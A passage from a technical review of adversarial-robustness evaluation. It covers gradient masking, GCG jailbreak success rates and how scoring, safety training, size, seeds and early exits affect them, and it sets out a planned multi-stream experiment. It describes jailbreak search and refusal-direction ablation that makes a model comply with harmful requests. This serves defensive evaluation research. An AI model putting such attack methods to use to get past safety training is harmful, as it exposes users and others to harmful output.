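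The checklist missed this because noise can weaken an attack without reversing any of the checklist's five comparisons. Attacks with many steps still beat attacks with one, and gradient attacks still beat random guessing. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checklist, and say that even the longer list may not cover every case. Averaging would not strengthen an attack on a network without randomness, so each new design needs an attack suited to how it computes.

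### Measures of how much masking there is

Gomes argued that masking is a matter of degree and tested several measures of it. One is the cosine similarity between the change a one-step attack makes to an image and the change PGD makes. A value near 1 means the first gradient already pointed towards the best attack PGD found. Another measure compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a nearby point on the boundary between two classes. The table also shows how many points higher accuracy was under PGD than under AutoAttack.

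| Network | One step against PGD | Image against boundary | PGD's overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.0 |
| PGD training, limit 8 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| One-step training, limit 16 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping during training | 0.12 | 0.14 | 11.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 34.5 |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.21 | 28.5 |

Gomes preferred the first measure because it tracked the gap between one-step and stronger attacks, and ranked the boundary measure last. But the undefended network has the lowest value on the first measure, although PGD breaks it completely. A low value on that measure means that one step is a poor attack, which is less serious than PGD failing.

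The boundary measure seems better suited to that problem. Of all the networks Gomes tested, the three with the lowest values on this measure were the three on which PGD overestimated accuracy the most. That pattern was identified only after the fact and in only three networks, so someone would need to check it on others before relying on it.

Gomes also warns that the values depend on the architecture, so an evaluator has to know what a robust network of the same design scores before interpreting a result. For a new architecture, that baseline doesn't exist until someone has trained and thoroughly attacked a robust version.

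*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes structural gradient alignment, a measure based on the idea that a robust network's gradient follows the shapes in an image. The method computes one gradient per image, keeps mainly the signs of its entries and turns them into a greyscale picture. It then finds the edges in that picture and in the original image, and scores how well the two sets of edges match.

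Wang and colleagues used the scores to rank 38 image classifiers and vision-language models. With ten unlabelled public images, the scores put two models in the same order as PGD 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring 14 networks took 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one of them. Agreement fell to 62.1% when the researchers shuffled the positions of the gradient's entries, so the gradient's shape provides much of the signal.

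The ranking holds only among models with the same task, type of perturbation limit and reference attack. Those groups included different architectures, so the measure is not limited to one design, but its accuracy varied between designs. Within groups of ResNet, ConvNeXt or Swin networks, with settings chosen for each group, it ordered at least 97% of pairs correctly. For standard vision transformers the figure was 78% to 91%, and their gradients looked patchy. Wang and colleagues say there is still no theory covering different architectures. A new design could therefore score low because of how its layers arrange the gradient, whether or not it is robust.

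The measure is also untested as a detector of masking. It was judged by its agreement with PGD and AutoAttack, so high agreement does not show that it detects what those attacks miss. The two attacks gave conflicting results for three pairs of networks. On those pairs, the measure mostly matched AutoAttack when its settings were chosen without any robustness data, but mostly matched PGD when they were tuned to PGD. Because the measure compares edges in pictures, it has no direct equivalent for text prompts.

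### Checking the attack on a problem with a known answer

All these results depend on attack software that works. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators that an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, gives a fix for each kind of failure, and tests them on more than 15 models in three domains. Two of the failures were new and affected many popular attack programs.

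A more direct check gives the attack a problem with a known solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes one such check, the binarization test. For each test image, the evaluator keeps all of the network's layers except the last and fits a new two-class output layer on top. The new layer separates points inside the allowed region around the image from points on the region's edge, so the edge points are adversarial by construction. The evaluator then runs the attack on this modified network, along with a random search to check that the problem isn't too easy to test the attack.

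The test plants adversarial inputs, so a solution certainly exists, and an attack that fails to find one is either flawed or misled by the gradients. The test suits a new architecture well because the modified network keeps all of its unusual connections. An attack that passes could still miss the real adversarial inputs if they are harder to reach than the planted ones.

### GCG scores depend on who measures them

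Text attacks add another difficulty because the same attack can get very different scores on the same model. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists published success rates for GCG against Llama-2-7B on one set of harmful requests. The rates are 88% from Zou et al., 68% from Guo et al. (2024), 43% from Liu et al. (2024), 33% from Zhu et al. (2024), and 23.7% from Paulus et al. (2025).

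The randomness of the search seems unlikely to explain all of the spread, though Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think it is probably the cause. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG ten times per prompt with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the success rate was between 2 and 5 points. They attacked other models, but a spread of 64 points would still need further causes, likely including differences in the attack's settings, the software and the scoring method. Researchers comparing two architectures therefore can't take one model's score from the literature and measure only the other.

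The scoring method alone can change a result by 30 points. Many studies count an attack as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method, often called prefix matching, also counts nonsensical or off-topic replies as successes. Tan and colleagues scored the same attacks with prefix matching and with GPT-4o, which judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
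|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmful requests | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding requests | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, coding requests | 80.6% | 63.4% |

The scoring method can also change how two models compare. On coding requests, Llama-3.2-1B looks 12 points safer than Qwen2.5-0.5B when responses are scored by matching refusal phrases, but less than 3 points safer when GPT-4o judges them, a gap within the variation between seeds. An architecture that changed only the wording of a model's refusals could gain or lose many points under phrase matching.

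A small search budget can also produce low attack success rates. Tan and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on only 4.0% of harmful requests to GPT-OSS-20B, as judged by GPT-4o, and concluded that larger models are more robust. Their search ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates each, which may have been too short for a model of that size.

Evaluators also need a control without any search. Ciosek and colleagues added a suffix of random tokens to each HarmBench prompt for Llama-2-7B. The random suffixes succeeded 8.1% of the time and GCG succeeded 17.2% of the time, so nearly half of GCG's success rate on this model could be reached without optimisation. On Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 5.9% and 49.4%.

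### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator trains a standard model and a four-stream model in the same way, then runs GCG on both with the same budget and the same 200 harmful requests. GCG succeeds on 60% of requests to the standard model and 25% of requests to the four-stream model. The evaluator then tries the suffixes that GCG found for the standard model on the four-stream model, and they succeed on 45% of requests.

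Transferred suffixes broke the multi-stream model on 90 requests, so at least 45% of the requests have a working suffix. GCG with full access to the weights broke only 50, which made the model look much safer at first. GCG missed a working suffix for at least 40 requests, and succeeded on at most 56% of those known to have one. The search was allowed to use the transferred suffixes, so its lower success rate is a failure of the search.

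The two attacks may also have broken different requests. If they broke none of the same ones, 140 requests, or 70%, would have a working suffix, more than GCG found on the standard model. The evaluator should therefore count every request that either attack broke.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the direct rate on the same target. Here the ratio is 45/25, or 1.8. For their robust ResNet-50, attacked with examples transferred from the standard one, it was 0.4/32.2, or about 0.01. A value well above 1 is the warning sign, because the direct attack has done worse despite using more information about the target.

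To find the cause, the evaluator should first check whether the software reads the gradient from only one of the four streams, by comparing predicted and actual loss changes at tiny steps. If the software is correct, the evaluator can start GCG on the multi-stream model from the transferred suffixes, try a single-stream substitute in the backward pass, and give both models ten times the budget.

Suppose these stronger attacks succeed on 66% of requests to the standard model and 64% of requests to the multi-stream model. Then the original 35-point gap was almost entirely due to masking. Suppose instead that they succeed on 95% and 50%, and that both rates have levelled off. Then the first GCG run missed half of the multi-stream model's known weaknesses, but as far as any attack has shown, that model still has a working suffix for far fewer requests than the standard model.

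The 45% transfer rate could also be wrong. Suppose the evaluator tried ten transferred suffixes per request and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, while the direct attack had one try and a stricter judge. With one try each and the same judge, the transfer rate might fall to 12% and the direct rate stay at 25%. Transfer would no longer beat the direct attack, so this sign of masking would disappear. The multi-stream model's advantage might then be real, but it would still have to pass the other tests.

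## Attributing a difference to architecture rather than training, size or chance

Even if the multi-stream model in that example keeps its advantage through all eight tests, and so really has fewer adversarial prompts than the standard model, the extra streams might not be the reason. Models with different architectures usually also differ in training data, safety training and size, and even two training runs of the same design produce models with different weaknesses.

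### Safety training

GCG's success rate varies widely even among transformers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) ran the same configuration of the attack on three transformers of similar size, with 500 steps, a 20-token suffix for each request and 256 candidate swaps per step. The attack succeeded 41.0% of the time on Mistral-7B, 6.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the low rates on Qwen and Llama to heavier safety training. That is plausible, but the models also differ in pretraining data, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

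In a separate run, GCG succeeded 22.0% of the time on Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with 7 billion weights. That is about half its success rate on Mistral but higher than its rate on Llama, so whether state-space models appear harder or easier to attack than transformers depends on which transformer is used for comparison.

Safety training may produce a similar mechanism in different architectures. The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction linked to refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan took this direction from Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's activations and removed it from Falcon-Mamba, which then complied with 44.0% of plain harmful requests, up from 10.5%. Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction had about the same effect (41.5%), and removing a random direction had almost none (9.0%). Refusal therefore seems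 to depend on something both models learned in training, although only Llama uses attention.

The source-label experiment controlled for training by giving an ordinary model the same fine-tuning as the new architecture. The fine-tuning explained most of the drop in GCG's success.

The protection from safety training also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared attacks on seven models in their default state, then reused the same attacks after adding an ordinary system prompt that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another's on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as low as 2%. For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the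 five personalities raised the success rate. Two architectures therefore need testing under the same system prompts, preferably several, because the model that is more robust under one prompt may be less robust under another.

### Size

A new architecture often has more weights, which could affect robustness on their own. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size on the Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data but range from 14 million to 12 billion weights, and on Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, and counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand.

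The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. The effect of size was just as inconsistent among the Qwen2.5 classifiers.

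The chat versions of Qwen2.5, which have had safety training, did become steadily harder to attack as model size increased. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from the same amount of safety training. Their adversarial training experiments fit this explanation, since larger classifiers needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness.

GCG might also do worse on larger models because its search works less well on them. Tan and colleagues prefer this explanation for their results, and suggest that the search gets stuck because larger models have more complicated loss surfaces. Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models took more GCG steps to reach a given success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

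Size had a similarly uneven effect on Pythia under two attacks that use no gradients, one of which tries random suffixes. Random guessing succeeds more often when working suffixes are more common, so where larger models resisted it better, they probably had fewer such suffixes. After adversarial training, larger models also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the added text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through it. No model resisted well when the text was at the start. Size therefore seems to improve behaviour in some cases, especially with safety training, but in others it may only make successful attacks harder to find.

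Size is easy to match for hyper-connections, because a four-stream model needs only a small number of extra weights to control the routing.

### Identical training, different weaknesses

Chance can affect robustness as much as model size does. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an earlier version of the scaling study, Howe, Zajac and colleagues varied two details that researchers usually ignore: which checkpoint from the last 10% of pretraining they started from, and the random starting values of the classifier's output layer. Together these changed robustness by as much as a tenfold change in size, or more, and the checkpoint had the larger effect.

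In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (October 2026) measured the effect of chance on a larger scale. They began with 75 base models of a billion weights each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. The three models for each dataset differed only in the random seed for pretraining, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. The researchers gave each base model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time, to make 150 models. They then collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each model did not refuse.

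The measure of similarity between two models is the correlation between their non-refusal rates across the prompts, corrected for the noise of using only 20 replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts work best on both models.

| What differed between the two models | Average correlation | Share of pairs with the same best attack template |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-training seed only | 0.984 | 67% |
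| Pretraining seed as well | 0.811 | 27% |
| Pretraining data as well | 0.779 | Not reported |

Changing the pretraining seed mattered much more than also changing the data. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run, even with the same data.

Reusing the seed would not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the new models were nearly as different from the original, and from each other, as models trained from different seeds. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations seem to be enough to make training produce a different model.

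When a prompt got past one model's refusals at least nine times in ten, it did the same on 60.9% of models from another pretraining run on the same data. So if suffixes from a single-stream model often fail to transfer to a four-stream model, the evaluator needs to know how often they fail on a second single-stream model before attributing the failures to architecture.

The average success rate also varied by chance. One model's average typically lay 3.44 percentage points from the average for its dataset, and using three pretraining runs reduced this error to 1.99 points. Comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time. These figures come from fixed prompts and small models, and the judge missed many refusals, so GCG's success rate could vary more or less between runs.

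### How many models a comparison needs

Suppose GCG succeeds on 60 of 100 prompts for a standard model and on 45 of 100 for a multi-stream one. The standard error of the gap, which is its typical error from testing a limited number of prompts, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.070$$

The 15-point gap is about 2.1 standard errors, which researchers would usually call statistically significant. But this calculation accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it supports the claim that these two models differ without showing that architecture caused the difference.

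Now suppose that success rates vary between training runs of the same architecture with a standard deviation of 10 points, a figure assumed for illustration. With $k$ models per architecture, the standard error from this source is

$$10 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With one model per architecture, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points, so the 15-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. Testing a million prompts would not help, because the variation is between models. With five models per architecture, the standard error falls to 6.3 points and the gap becomes about 2.4 standard errors.

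The table also includes the spread that Chang and colleagues measured. Its last column adds the error from testing each model on its own set of 100 prompts.

| Spread between training runs | Models per architecture | Gap in standard errors, seeds only | Gap in standard errors, seeds and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (assumed) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| 10 points (assumed) | 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 3.44 points (measured) | 1 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
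| 3.44 points (measured) | 5 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

With five models per architecture, the evaluator has to estimate the spread from only ten models, which raises the usual significance threshold from about 2 standard errors to 2.3. At the assumed spread, even a 15-point gap would therefore be borderline. Counting only seed variation, an evaluator would need four models per architecture at the measured spread, and 32 at the assumed one, for a 5-point gap to reach two standard errors.

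### One set of weights at several depths

Researchers can avoid some of this variation by comparing different versions of the same trained model. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, did this with early exits, which let a model produce its reply from an intermediate layer to save computation. They froze the 32-layer models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B and added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21. Each exit is one new transformer block and a normalisation step, trained to imitate the full model's predictions.

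They ran GCG for 150 steps against each exit and the full model, using 50 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The table also shows accuracy, with no attack, on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage.

| Model and last original layer used | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
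| LLaMA2-7B, layer 15 | 36% | 46% | 36.9% | 63.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, layer 32 | 44% | 54% | 40.9% | 76.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 61.4% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B, layer 32 | 28% | 28% | 62.1% | 79.2% |

Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallow exits are consistently more robust. The difference on HarmBench between layer 15 and the full model is about 3.5 standard errors for LLaMA3, but the 8-point difference for LLaMA2 is only about 0.8 standard errors and could easily be due to the choice of requests.

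All the exits of a model share its early layers, so differences in its pretraining run or safety training can't explain the gap between them. The exits still differ in ability, though. LLaMA3's exit after layer 15 scores only 31.0% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and a model that weak may fail to produce a useful harmful reply even if it doesn't refuse. The exit after layer 18 is more informative, because it nearly matches the full model on MMLU and GCG still succeeded against it much less often than against the full model. But it is still less able on HellaSwag, where it scores 21 points lower. The new exit blocks may also contribute to the gap, because they learned to imitate the full model on educational text, with no training aimed at refusals.

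The results also do not show whether shallow exits have fewer adversarial prompts or are harder to search. The final GCG loss for LLaMA3 was about three times as high at layer 15 as at full depth, which is consistent with either explanation. Najmuldeen and Mousavi used only GCG and describe their findings as associations. Testing the full model's successful suffixes on the exits and running the search for more steps would help distinguish the two explanations.

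At layer 15, GCG succeeded on 36% of HarmBench requests against LLaMA2 and 4% against LLaMA3, although both models' exits had the same design and training procedure. The gap between the models is larger than the gap between any two exit depths in either model.

### The missing experiment for multi-stream models

A controlled experiment on multi-stream connections would train four kinds of model from scratch:

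- one ordinary residual stream
- two mHC streams
- four mHC streams
- four streams with the mixing matrices frozen to the identity

In the frozen version, each stream passes unchanged from layer to layer, but every layer still learns which streams to read from and write to. Comparing this version with the full four-stream model isolates the effect of mixing, and comparing it with the one-stream model isolates the effect of learned reading and writing.

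A model with frozen mixing will probably still match the unfrozen one in ordinary performance. Alimaskina and colleagues froze the mixing matrices in five of every six layers, and perplexity on held-out text from the training source barely changed, going from 26.22 to 25.93 in their smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one. The larger model did 8% worse on one other dataset, however. Liu and colleagues also used a model with identity mixing as a baseline, and *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, adopted identity mixing as its permanent design. The mixing has to be frozen from the start of training, because Zhao and colleagues found that imposing this on the early layers of a finished model did much more damage.

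A fifth version needs no training. Like the converted ModernBERT encoders, it checks that the attack software gives the same results on one stream and on four. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) gives a neutral setting for each part of mHC. With four streams, every read weight is 1/4, every write weight is 1 and the mixing matrix is the identity. If every stream holds $x$, the layer reads

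$$\tfrac{1}{4}x + \tfrac{1}{4}x + \tfrac{1}{4}x + \tfrac{1}{4}x = x$$

and adds $F(x)$ to every stream, so each becomes $x + F(x)$, exactly as in an ordinary residual network. The evaluator can therefore copy the weights of a one-stream model into this version and average the streams at the end.

All the models should have nearly the same number of weights, the same pretraining data and the same safety training. Ordinary performance is harder to match, since mHC can improve it. One solution is to compare the models twice, once after equal amounts of training and once at checkpoints with equal performance on ordinary text. Before any attack, the evaluator should check how often each model refuses plain harmful requests and harmless ones.

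Each design needs at least five pretraining runs, for a total of 20. Given the spread Chang and colleagues measured, a gap of about 4.4 points between two designs would then equal two standard errors. Repeating each base model's safety training with a second seed takes little compute by comparison and, by their figures, would reduce the standard error by about a tenth.

Every model should face the same requests, system prompts, judge and attack budget. The attacks should include standard GCG and PGD on embeddings, versions adapted to the streams, a gradient-free search, and suffixes transferred from the other models. Some of those models should be different training runs of the same design, to show how often transfer fails by chance. The evaluator should report both the success rate of standard GCG and the share of requests that at least one attack broke.

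The evaluator should write down in advance what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| The streams have no effect | Gaps between designs are no larger than training runs of one design would produce by chance |
| More streams leave fewer adversarial prompts | Success falls from one stream to two to four under all the attacks combined, and the gap remains as the budget grows |
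| More streams only make the search harder | Standard GCG does worse on the multi-stream models, but the combined attacks break all the designs about equally often |
| Mixing between streams causes the difference | The frozen four-stream model behaves like the one-stream model, and the full four-stream model does not |
| Learned reading and writing cause the difference | The frozen and full four-stream models behave alike, and both differ from the one-stream model |
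| Better general performance causes the difference | The gap disappears between checkpoints with equal performance |

A finding of no effect needs a stated margin, meaning the largest gap that would count as negligible. With five runs per design and a standard deviation of 3.44 points across runs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between two designs extends about 5 points either way. An observed gap of 3 points would then be consistent with a true gap of 7 points but not one of 10.

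Computing time is probably the main obstacle. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-weight model took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so 20 runs would take about 300,000 hours. Models with a billion weights would need much less, but a null result from them would be harder to interpret, because one stream dominated in the small models that Alimaskina and colleagues studied. The evaluator would have to measure how many streams each model used.
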